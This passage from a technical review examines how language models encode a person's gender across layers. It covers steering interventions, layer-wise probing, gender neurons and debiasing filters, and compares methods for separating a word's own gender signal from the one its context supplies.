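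In this example, scaling is necessary because other layers have already contributed to the female association, so gender is not confined to layer 18. Prakash and Lee's results for LLaMA-3-8B fit this explanation, since replacing five layers together reversed most preferences without scaling. But the "Male" activation at layer 18 might also just be weak. Ahsan and colleagues describe gender as highly localised, and the unscaled results support this better for Gemma and OLMo-2-32B than for the other two models.

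Scaling an activation may also make a model behave in ways it normally never does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that an intervention can produce the expected output through a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. They built a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to examples of B. The network then classified these examples as A, but for one of them, the only active unit was one that no natural example of A had activated. When they moved the changed vectors back into the range of natural A examples, this unit became inactive and the classification no longer flipped.

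Some of this problem remains even without the scaling, because a replacement combines parts of vectors that may never occur together. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural vectors that fill a circle. If the radius is 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Leaving the circle can be harmless if it does not affect the later layers, so the distance alone does not determine whether a test is fair.

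Ahsan and colleagues checked for damage by measuring perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well. Llama-3.1-8B scored 500 descriptions from before and after the replacement, and the average barely changed. Descriptions from a deliberately faulty intervention averaged 15.54, about four times as high. This shows that the model still wrote fluently, but it doesn't rule out that the patient's gender changed through an unusual route.

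A more direct check would compare the altered vectors with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for a different question. It measures the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, and compares these with the natural variation at the same positions. Ahsan and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

The results without scaling are therefore the most convincing evidence that these models use gender information at the condition's name. They include the result for "preeclampsia" in OLMo-7B, so the evidence for that model does not come only from doubled activations. The scaled results show that later layers can respond to a gender signal at this position, but they are a poor measure of how much of the normal signal comes from layer 18.

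Another experiment gives some evidence that a doubled activation can act like gender stated in words. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital records of women with anxiety, replaced gendered words with "patient", and asked OLMo-7B whether the patient was at risk of depression. To assign a gender, they doubled the whole vector for "Male" or "Female" and inserted it at the prompt's last token in layer 18. The model answered "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, with a spread of 2.2 points across four wordings of the question. When they stated the gender in the prompt instead, the difference was 3.6 points.

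## How depth changes the balance between word and context

The layer at which Ahsan and colleagues could change a patient's gender varied between models. Other studies locate gender in the first layers, the upper layers or the last layer. These findings differ partly because of how vectors change with depth in general and partly because the studies measured different things.

### How much a word's vector varies between sentences

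Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how strongly a word's vector depends on the sentence. If a word occurs in n sentences and vⱼ is its vector in sentence j at some layer, its self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of different sentences:

self-similarity = (1 / (n² − n)) Σ cos(vⱼ, vₖ), for j ≠ k

A word's self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences, is 1 if the vectors are all the same, as in ELMo's layer 0, and falls as context changes them more.

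Raw self-similarity can mislead because the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine. In GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If the average for random words is 0.99, the vectors of a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 differ more between sentences than the vectors of random words differ from each other. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average cosine of random words in the same layer from the self-similarity.

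After this correction, self-similarity fell with depth in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. It was lowest in GPT-2, where it was close to zero in the last layer. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest values despite having few meanings, so the variety of a word's contexts seems to matter more than how many meanings it has.

Part of the fall in GPT-2 comes from the correction. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so subtracting 0.6 leaves at most 0.4, and subtracting 0.99 leaves at most 0.01, even for a word whose vector never changes. The near-zero value in the last layer is therefore poor evidence that the word's own contribution has disappeared. Dividing each corrected value by the maximum possible in that layer would make the layers easier to compare.

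Ethayarajh also reports that a single direction explains, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, and concludes that a static embedding would be a poor replacement for those vectors. This figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition. By that definition, if ten vectors of equal length all have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, one direction explains 55% of the variance. If the vectors are identical, as in ELMo's layer 0, one direction explains all of it. The low figure would make sense if the calculation first subtracted the word's average vector. It would then show that the variation around the average is spread over many directions, not how much of the vector stays the same across contexts.

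Self-similarity is only a rough guide for gender, because the vector for "nurse" may vary with the topic and grammar of the sentence while its gender score stays the same.

### Word identity at the top of a model

A model's training task affects how much information about the word remains in the upper layers. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained Transformers of the same design on the same text to predict the next word, predict hidden words as BERT does, or translate. At each layer, they sorted the vectors for occurrences of 1,000 frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and calculated how much information a vector's cluster gives about its token.

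This information declined from the bottom layer to the top in the next-word model, and declined much less in the translation model. In the hidden-word model, it declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers. The difference between the next-word and hidden-word models makes sense because the top layer of a next-word model has to predict the following token, while that of a hidden-word model has to predict the token at the same position.

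This is consistent with the falling self-similarity in BERT, because a word's vector can vary a great deal between sentences and the word can still be identified from it, as long as some part of the vector stays constant.

The final layer is therefore a special case in both types of model. In BERT, a job title's lexical gender signal may be strong there because the model has to recover the title from that vector. This could be one reason the Dutch job titles kept their own gender association after "de vrouw", since Klein and colleagues used final-layer vectors. In a left-to-right model, any gender signal in the final vector of "nurse" may come from a pronoun the model predicts next.

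In newer left-to-right models, too, the effect of context does not grow steadily with depth. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such results. In Llama-2, which has 32 layers, information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8. In GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the vectors for two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again toward the end, although the models' predictions continued to diverge. Neither result is about gender, but a study of only the last layer of such a model could also miss a contextual gender signal.

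### The layer where information arrives

In BERT, context does most to help interpret a word in the early layers. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) trained probes to assign words to 34 classes, such as "organization" for "Apple" in "Apple stock rises" and "food" in "Apple juice is healthy". The score rose with depth, but the largest gain was 4 points, from layer 0 to layer 1, and the top two layers added little. Their layer 0 seems to have passed through one attention block already, since they list BERT's input vectors separately, so the largest gain would be from the first block to the second.

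The later layers also improved the part of the vector that does not depend on the sentence. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues averaged each word's layer-10 vectors over its sentences. These averages worked better for this task than any other static embedding they tried, including GloVe. However, such an average still contains whatever a word's usual contexts have in common.

A probe's accuracy at a layer reflects everything that the layers up to that point have contributed. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measure what each layer adds to the one before. The simpler version is the difference in accuracy between neighbouring layers. The other version gives the probe both layers' vectors, joined end to end, so that information lost in the newer layer does not hide what that layer adds:

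gainₗ = accuracy(vₗ and vₗ₋₁) − accuracy(vₗ₋₁)

Suppose a probe's accuracy is 60%, 80%, 86%, 88% and 87% in layers 0 to 4. Accuracy peaks at layer 3, but by the simpler measure, layer 1 contributes 20 of the 28 points gained between layers 0 and 3, and layer 3 contributes only 2.

Kunz and Kuhlmann applied these measures to grammatical tasks in seven BERT models, each for a different language. The averages differ in the same way as in the example:

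| What the probe predicts | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of all gains in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word's part of speech, where it is the usual one | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| A word's part of speech, where it is an unusual one | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| The word it depends on grammatically | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| The word that one depends on | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

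Words used as an unusual part of speech, such as "run" as a noun, are the closest case to gender signalled by context, because the probe has to rely on the surrounding words. In these cases, accuracy peaks almost five layers after the largest gain. But the models vary widely. In the third task, the first three layers contributed 79% of the gains in the Czech model and only 27% in the Hebrew one.

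Curves for gender might look different if researchers plotted the gain from each layer to the next. Schröter and Basirat found that noun gender was easiest to read between layers 9 and 11 of multilingual BERT, but most of that information may have become available much earlier. An early gain would not necessarily come from context, because the first layers also add lexical information.

### Gender in the layers of encoder models

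Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed several encoder models layer by layer on 396,347 biographies labelled with the person's gender. They used description-length probing, which measures how easily a probe learns the labels as well as how accurate it becomes.

The method treats the labels as a message. Suppose a sender has to transmit the gender labels to a receiver who already has the vectors. With two possible labels and no other knowledge, each label costs one bit. The sender transmits a first block of labels at this price. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next block, and they repeat this with all the labels sent so far. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, that label costs

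−log₂ p

bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 but only 0.07 bits for p = 0.95. A probe that needs many examples makes the early blocks expensive, even if it is accurate in the end. Compression is the number of labels divided by the total number of bits. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its values of more than 20 fit only this version.)

Compression in the first layers was low in BERT-base and high in BERT-large. It then fell in all models, and close to the final layers it was lower than in a copy of the model with random weights. In the final layer it rose to its highest value, 23.47 in BERT-base and 23.08 in BERT-large. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that the early layers suppress gender and the later ones restore it.

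The layers in between must still contain the gender information that a probe finds in the final layer, because each layer computes its vectors only from those of the layer below. The information may be at other tokens there, or in a form that is harder for the probe to learn. The copy with random weights also mixes the tokens' vectors, and a probe can apparently still detect words such as "she" afterwards. A score below this baseline therefore means only that gender has become harder to read.

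The meaning of the peak is also uncertain, because the paper does not specify which token's vector the probe received or whether the biographies still contained pronouns. A probe would reach a compression of 23.47 if it gave the right answer a probability of 97% every time. Occupations and interests alone could hardly make gender so predictable, so the texts probably contained pronouns or other cues. In that case the curve mostly describes stated gender, although the paper defines it as a measure of bias.

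The rise at the end resembles the return of word identity in Voita and colleagues' hidden-word model. If a biography contains "she", the final layer may make gender easy to read because it makes "she" easy to identify. Consistent with this, when Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the models further to predict occupations, compression fell substantially, especially in the final layers, which no longer had to predict words. But they found the same late peak in JINA Embeddings, a model for finding relevant documents, so word prediction may not be the whole explanation.

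### Neurons that respond to gendered words

In two newer left-to-right models, gender seems to be concentrated at the other end. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for gender neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A neuron here is a single number inside a feed-forward block. They ran feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences through the models and selected neurons that were clearly more active, and more often active, for one category than for the other two.

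One set of sentences has exactly one gendered or neutral term each, such as "adwoman", and at least one matching pronoun. The other is about people with stereotypically male or female traits. The table shows where the selected neurons were, with the first block numbered 0:

| Model and sentences | Layers 0–5 | Layers 6–15 | Layers 16–25 | Layers 26 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gendered terms | 47.3% | 23.1% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
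| Qwen 2.5, gendered terms | 78.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1, traits | 41.1% | 5.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, traits | 90.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |

If the neurons were spread evenly, the first six layers would contain about 19% of them in Llama and 21% in Qwen. The exception is Llama with the second set, which has slightly more neurons in the last six layers than in the first six. But these percentages are consistent with a total of just 73 neurons, so they may not mean much.

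You et al. calculated neuron activity over all tokens of a sentence, including "she" and "adwoman". A neuron that responds only to such words would count as a gender neuron, and the first layers are enough to recognise a word. The concentration of gender neurons in the early layers is therefore good evidence of where these models register cues, but it does not show where information about gender reaches the other words in the sentence. Repeating the selection of neurons without the gendered words and pronouns would separate the two.

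Where the neurons are found also depends on how they are selected. With an older method that You and colleagues tested, 41.9% of the neurons in Qwen, for the second set, were in layers 16 to 25, compared with 1.9% with their own method. They prefer their method because it gave better control when they asked the models to rewrite sentences in a given gender while switching off the neurons for the other two categories. But the effects were small. Keeping only the feminine neurons raised the share of feminine words by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen and 0.89 in Llama for the first set. They also switched off neurons in all layers at once, so the test does not show that those in early layers matter most.

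### Removing gender from one layer at a time

Another approach is to remove gender from a layer and see how the output changes. Liang, Dufter and Schütze did this in BERT in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations* (2020). For each layer, they computed a gender direction from 46 family words such as "father" and "sister". They then subtracted each token's component along that direction and passed the result to the next layer.

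To measure the effect, they gave the model 320 sentences such as "[MASK] is a professor" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" for the hidden word. In BERT-base, the more likely pronoun was on average about seven times as likely as the other. Removing the direction from every layer reduced this ratio to about 1.4. When they changed only one layer, the effect was strongest in layers 7 to 10 of 12.

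They conclude that BERT processes gender mostly in its upper layers. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that removing this direction affects the pronoun most in those layers. If they remove it earlier, later blocks can add the job's gender association back. In the last layers, the mask's vector may already represent the choice between "he" and "she" along a different direction from the one that separates "father" from "sister". Their results also suggest that gender is spread over most layers. This fits *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (2021), which reports that debiasing worked best when applied to all tokens in all layers.

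In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), probes were used to predict which answer a model would choose in tests of gender bias, rather than a word's gender. The few failures were all in the earliest layers. The probes also succeeded in layers whose attention heads showed little bias, as expected, because information can remain readable many layers after the block that supplied it.

### Which layers one can compare

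The studies differ in the token they read and in where its gender comes from:

| Study | Model | Token read or changed | Source of gender | Layer of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veeman and Basirat | ELMo | A noun | Its own noun class | 0 of 2 |
| Schröter and Basirat | Multilingual BERT | A noun | Its own noun class | 9 to 11 of 12 |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | BERT, RoBERTa, JINA | Not specified | A biography | Final layer |
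| *It's How You Ask* | Llama-3.2-3B | Average of all tokens | A first name at the end | 5 of 28 |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | All tokens | Gendered words or traits | First six layers, with one exception |
| Liang and colleagues | BERT-base | All tokens, judged by the predicted pronoun | A job title | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| Ahsan and colleagues | OLMo-7B | Last token of a disease name | An inserted "Male" activation | 18 of 32 |
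| Ahsan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Last token of a disease name | An inserted "Male" activation | 5 of 32 |

The last two rows can be compared fairly because only the model differs. Both models have 32 layers, so the gap between layers 5 and 18 is evidence that left-to-right models of similar size can respond to gender at very different depths. Llama and Qwen can also be compared fairly within the study by You and colleagues, as can the encoder models within the one by Zakizadeh and Pilehvar.

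The two rows on noun class are not directly comparable because the languages, the probes and the way the models split words all differ. In BERT-base, a probe most easily reads the gender of the person in a biography in the final layer, while removing a direction most changes the pronoun predicted for a job title in layers 7 to 10. These results are compatible because they measure different things. The layer 5 results for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B do not confirm each other, because the models differ in depth and one result comes from reading the gender of a name, the other from inserting a male signal at the name of a disease.

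The table has no measurements across all layers of a contextual gender signal on a neutral word, such as "betrayed" after "the waitress". Klafka and Ettinger measured this signal directly, but only in the top two layers. The results on word classes and grammar suggest that much of the signal would appear in the first few layers of BERT. Repeating their experiment at every layer could test this.

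## Methods for separating the word's share from the context's share

A gender score for a name or job title at one layer combines what the word contributes with what the sentence contributes. Most methods for separating the two subtract a vector, such as the word's input vector, its vector when it appears without a sentence, or its average vector over many sentences. These subtractions remove different parts of the word's contribution.

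### Two names and two pronouns

Take the sentences "In her speech, Maria thanked the staff" and "In his speech, Maria thanked the staff", and the same two sentences with "David". Suppose that the names have these gender scores at some layer, with positive scores for female:

| | After "her" | After "his" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| David | −0.2 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

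The overall mean is 0.4. Maria's average is 1.4 above it and David's is 1.4 below it, so the name effect is ±1.4. This is the lexical gender signal. The averages for the two pronouns are 0.7 above and below the mean, so the context effect, or contextual gender signal, is ±0.7. For Maria after "her", these parts add up to 0.4 + 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.5, but the score is 2.4. The remaining −0.1 is the interaction:

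score = mean + name effect + context effect + interaction

The interaction is 0.1 in size in all four cells because the pronoun shifts David's score by 1.6 but Maria's by only 1.2. The swapped sentence pairs of Zhao and colleagues measure such shifts for job titles, with the word's own effect canceling out. The mean belongs to neither share. It may come from the rest of the sentence, a male or female default, or the position of the gender direction's zero point.

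At layer 0, the context effect and the interaction are zero, because "Maria" has the same input vector in both sentences. In a left-to-right model, both effects are zero at every layer if the pronoun comes after the name, as in "Maria thanked the staff in her speech". This is true however well the model uses pronouns.

This design has a weakness when the name and pronoun conflict. In "In his speech, Maria thanked the staff", a model might treat "his" as referring to another person, so the pronoun would not affect the vector for "Maria". If the same happened with "David" after "her", the context effect would be half as large as in a model that always applied the pronoun to the name. Names that women and men share, such as "Jody", would reduce this problem.

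### How large interactions can be

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, applied the same arithmetic to whole vectors. They studied 78 English words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk", in six left-to-right models. If M[i,c] is the average vector of word i in class c, then

M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

where μ is the overall mean, α the word effect, β the class effect and γ the interaction. Averages over a limited number of sentences contain noise, which can look like an interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore split each word's sentences into two halves, calculated every component in both, and used the dot product of the two results as its size. Noise that differs between the halves then cancels on average.

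The interaction made up less than 1% of the total at layer 0. In the last layer it made up 10% to 25%, more than the class effect, which was 4% to 8%. The interaction also contained information about the class. After the researchers removed the word effect and the class direction that all words share, a probe could still distinguish the noun "walk" from the verb "walk" with 90% and 94% accuracy in the two models tested, where chance was 50%.

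If gender behaves the same way, a single context direction for all names would miss the part of a pronoun's effect that differs from name to name. But the interaction may well be smaller for gender, because the noun and the verb "walk" also differ in meaning, whereas "her" and "his" change little about Maria except her gender.

### Subtracting the input vector

The simplest way to remove the word's share is to subtract a probe's accuracy at layer 0 from its accuracy at a later layer. This can mislead if the later layer has lost information about the word. Suppose that in 70 of 100 sentences the name alone reveals the gender, and in the other 30 only a pronoun does. A probe on layer 0 gets the 70 right and guesses the rest, scoring 85%. If a later layer holds only the gender from the pronouns, a probe on it gets the 30 right and guesses the rest, scoring 65%. The difference is −20 points,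 even though the later layer has gained information about gender from the context.

Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conditional probing*, avoids this by giving the probe both vectors:

gain = performance(v₀ and vₖ) − performance(v₀ and zeros)

v₀ is the word's vector at layer 0 and vₖ is its vector at layer k, and the two are joined end to end. The zeros only keep the input the same length. In the example, a probe with both vectors gets all 100 sentences right, so the gain is 15 points. Kunz and Kuhlmann use the same idea for their per-layer gains, but they compare each layer with the one below it.

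Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on grammar and meaning, not on gender. For named entities and sentiment, it gave the same trends as the simple comparison. For part of speech in RoBERTa, the simple comparison suggested that information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available at layer 0 declines, while the information that layer 0 lacks persists much deeper into the model. A decline in a gender curve could therefore also come from the loss of lexical information alone.

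The method attributes to context everything that the probe cannot read at layer 0. This includes associations that the model retrieves later from the word itself, such as the female association of "preeclampsia" that Ahsan and colleagues found in layer 18. It also includes information that is already present at layer 0 but that a linear probe can read only after later layers change its format. A more powerful probe would miss less of this information but could memorise more. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which covers 25 models, reports that linear probes are more selective than small neural networks, meaning that less of their accuracy is due to memorising.

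The result also depends on whether the test words occurred in training, because a probe that can recall the usual label of "nurse" from v₀ makes the word's share look large. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of whether BERT's vectors show that one noun is a broader term for another, as "bird" is for "robin". Accuracy was above 90% if the narrower noun had occurred in training and below 60% if both nouns were new. In their own experiments, Cao and colleagues kept all forms of a word, such as "leg" and "legs", on the same side of the train-test split. They also subtracted the scores of probes trained on random vectors, which removes what a probe can achieve just by learning how common each label is.

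### Reading the word without its sentence

To remove associations that the model retrieves after layer 0, researchers can run the word through the model by itself and subtract its vector at the same layer:

context's share = vₖ(in the sentence) − vₖ(alone)

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows how much a model can add to a name that has no sentence around it. Barenholtz gave Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B the names of places and historical figures, one at a time, and trained linear probes on the vector of the last token. In Pythia, 97% of the names consist of several tokens, so layer 0 at that position represents only the final piece. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average:

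| Model and property | Last token, layer 0 | Average of all input vectors | Last token, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, year of death | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2, year of death | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Pythia, latitude | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2, latitude | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

A sentence cannot have contributed to these increases, but conditional probing would attribute them to context if its baseline were the last token's layer 0 vector. Using the average of the input vectors as the baseline would correct only part of the error. The study did not test gender, but a first name split into several tokens raises the same problem. The word-alone control solves it by comparing two vectors in which the model has already combined the tokens and retrieved what it associates with the name.

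The weakness of giving a model a word without context is that a lone word is an unusual input. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) point out in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* that BERT probably never encountered one in training. On tests of word similarity, vectors of lone words did much worse than vectors averaged over many sentences containing the word.

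A neutral sentence, such as An and colleagues' "Jody is a person", is a more natural baseline than a name alone, but it can also affect the name's measured gender. If it moved every name 0.3 toward male, every other sentence would appear to move names 0.3 further toward female than it does. The two-by-two design avoids this problem because it compares the two pronouns with each other. In a left-to-right model, a name at the very start of a text is already alone, because later words can't affect its representation.

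Cao and colleagues instead cut the word off from its sentence inside the model. They changed the attention weights so that each token drew only on itself, or equally on all the tokens available to it. To remove the word and keep the context, they masked the word or, in the left-to-right model, used the vector of the token before it. They trained new probes for every combination and compared the average losses. For recognising broader terms, removing the word cost Llama-3.1-8B 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing the context cost it 0.06. In ModernBERT, an encoder model, the losses were 0.11 and 0.15. (One passage in the paper reverses this pattern, but the tables and the abstract agree.)

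Letting each token attend only to itself would show what a word contributes to gender after layer 0, without a specially written sentence. But this also cuts the token off from the other pieces of its word, so a name split into several tokens would lose part of its own share. The altered attention may also produce vectors that never occur in normal use.

### Averaging over many sentences

Bommasani and colleagues estimated a word's share by averaging its vectors over many sentences at the same layer. Differences between the sentences largely cancel out, and subtracting the average from the word's vector in one sentence leaves that sentence's contribution. The average also includes associations that the model retrieves in late layers or assembles from several tokens.

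Averaging a word's vectors takes more sentences in later layers, because the vectors there vary more from sentence to sentence. With about five sentences per word, BERT-base's layer 1 did best on a test of verb similarity, where its scores correlated at 0.30 with human judgements. With about 500, layer 4 did best, with a correlation of 0.39. A study that averages over only a few sentences may therefore underestimate the word's share in the upper layers.

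The average includes the effect of the word's typical context, however many sentences it covers. Suppose that "her" adds 0.7 to the score of "nurse" and "his" subtracts 0.7, and that nine in ten sentences about nurses contain "her" and the rest "his". The pronouns then add 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.56 to the average, which is wrongly counted as part of the word's share. An and colleagues avoided this by putting every name into the same sentences. Averaging over these sentences removes the interaction between name and sentence from the name's score, but subtracting the average from a single vector leaves the interaction in the context's share.

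Even when a word's vector is well estimated, the amount of gender found in it also depends on the measure. Bommasani and colleagues applied several published measures of gender bias to BERT's averaged vectors. One rose until the second-to-last layer, another was highest at both ends of the model, and a third barely changed across layers.

One measure averages the cosines between job titles and gendered words, both male and female, so it rises whenever the vectors in a layer become more alike. In the 24-layer GPT-2, it gave 0.85, while a measure based on the difference between the female and male cosines gave 0.014. Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's vectors lie in a narrow cone, which probably explains the high value more than gender does.

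### One probe for the word and another for its context

Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, measured each share with its own probe instead of subtracting one share to get the other. They used a three-layer LSTM that reads text in both directions. They trained one probe to reconstruct a word's static embedding from its vector in a hidden layer, and another to predict the average embedding of substitutes that people had suggested for the word in its sentence. For "show" in a sentence about an IT show in Dubai, the substitutes included "exhibition" and "conference".

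The table gives the cosine between the prediction and the target. In the last two columns, the probes used the vectors from which the model predicts the word, before it has read it:

| Layer | Word | Substitutes | Word, before reading it | Substitutes, before reading the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

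Information about the word itself fell with depth, while information about its meaning in the sentence hardly changed. But the two targets overlap, so these scores are not shares of a total. The word's own embedding has an average cosine of 0.45 with the embedding of its substitutes, so a probe could reach that score without information from the context. The predictions were also better where the two targets were more alike. For "company" in the sense of companionship, the second probe's prediction was closest to "firm" and "corporation".

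To apply this to gender, a researcher would train one probe on the gender usually associated with the name and another on the gender of the pronoun. As in the two-by-two design, every name should occur equally often with each pronoun, so that the second probe cannot succeed just by recognising the name. The test names should also be absent from the training data. Aina and colleagues kept the training and test contexts separate but do not report doing the same for the words. Even with these controls, accuracy would not measure the size of either signal, because a probe can detect a small but consistent difference as reliably as a large one.

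### Separate dimensions for stereotype and stated gender

Limisiewicz and Mareček looked for dimensions of the vector that hold stereotype and others that hold stated gender. They measured stated gender at a hidden job title. To measure stereotype, they took the vector at a hidden pronoun when the job title was visible and subtracted the pronoun's vector when the title was also hidden.

The probe for stated gender has to predict −1 for "she", 1 for "he" and 0 for "they". The target for stereotype is calculated from the model's own predictions, as the logarithm of P(he)/P(she) with the job title visible minus the same logarithm with the title hidden. In BERT-base this was −2.85 for "nurse", so showing the title multiplied the odds of "she" over "he" by about 17. The values did not always match the labour statistics. For example, "salesperson" is classed as a male occupation in WinoBias but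 had a value of −0.68.

Both probes first multiply the difference d between the two vectors by the same orthogonal matrix O, which rotates d without stretching it. Each probe then multiplies every number by a weight of its own and subtracts a learned intercept k:

u = s ⊙ (O·d) − k

where s is the list of weights and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The prediction is the length of the positive part of u minus the length of its negative part. If u is (3, −4), the prediction is 3 − 4 = −1. Because the rotation does not enlarge or shrink any dimension, a weight shows how much its dimension matters for the task, as *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) explains.

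Training reduced most of the weights to almost zero, which left between 18 and 80 dimensions for stereotype, depending on the model. On new nouns, the predictions for stereotype correlated with the true values at 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.95 in BERT-large, but at only 0.45 in ELECTRA's top layer.

The filter rotates a vector, puts fixed values in the dimensions used for stereotype, and rotates the vector back. A second version leaves a dimension unchanged if its weight is larger for stated gender than for stereotype. Suppose a rotated vector is (3, 2, 5), with weights of (0.8, 0.3, 0) for stereotype and (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) for stated gender, and the fixed values are zero. Before rotation back, the first version gives (0, 0, 5) and the second gives (0, 2, 5).

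To see what this costs, Limisiewicz and Mareček had the filtered models predict hidden words in ordinary English text and hidden pronouns in paragraphs that mostly mention the person by name. The first two columns of numbers show how strongly nouns affect the choice between "he" and "she", using the same measure as in the earlier table for ELECTRA:

| Model | Job titles | Nouns that state gender | Correct words | Correct pronouns |
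|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, original | 0.099 | 1.363 | 51.6% | 79.9% |
| Filter on 4 layers | 0.033 | 0.061 | 47.9% | 74.7% |
| Same, sparing stated gender | 0.010 | 0.292 | 48.9% | 80.1% |
| BERT-base, original | 0.504 | 6.177 | 52.6% | 73.2% |
| Filter on 2 layers | 0.102 | 2.213 | 47.4% | 59.7% |
| Same, sparing stated gender | 0.145 | 2.965 | 48.0% | 62.0% |
| ELECTRA, original | 0.367 | 1.360 | 49.9% | 65.2% |
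| Filter on 2 layers | 0.073 | 0.048 | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Same, sparing stated gender | 0.101 | 0.488 | 43.3% | 69.1% |

The filter greatly reduced the effect of job titles and lowered accuracy on ordinary words by about 3 to 7 points. Preserving stated gender mattered most for female pronouns. With the first version of the filter on two layers, ELECTRA predicted 72.1% of male pronouns correctly but only 24.9% of female ones. With the second version, the figures were 72.1% and 66.1%. BERT-base benefited much less.

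The method separates stereotype from stated gender, which is not the same as separating word from context. Because the job title is hidden, the experiment does not show how much of the vector for a visible "nurse" after "she" comes from the word and how much from the context. The method also has to keep or remove each dimension whole, even one that holds both stereotype and stated gender, and its probes can find only linear patterns. Limisiewicz and Mareček add that later layers may recover what the filter removes, which is why they filtered only the top layers. Even when they removed all the dimensions for stated gender, some gender information remained, since BERT-large still predicted 54.5% to 76.3% of the pronouns correctly.

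A successor for larger left-to-right models has a similar limit. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) changed the weights of feed-forward blocks in two Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B to remove stereotype while keeping stated gender. They estimated that the influence of stereotype on the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" fell by 45% to 51%, but that of stated gender also fell, by 36% to 40%. Their mathematical guarantee that stated gender survives requires the two signals to lie at right angles and to be independent of each other once the vector is known. They consider this independence unlikely in a real model and gave up the guarantee in the version they tested.
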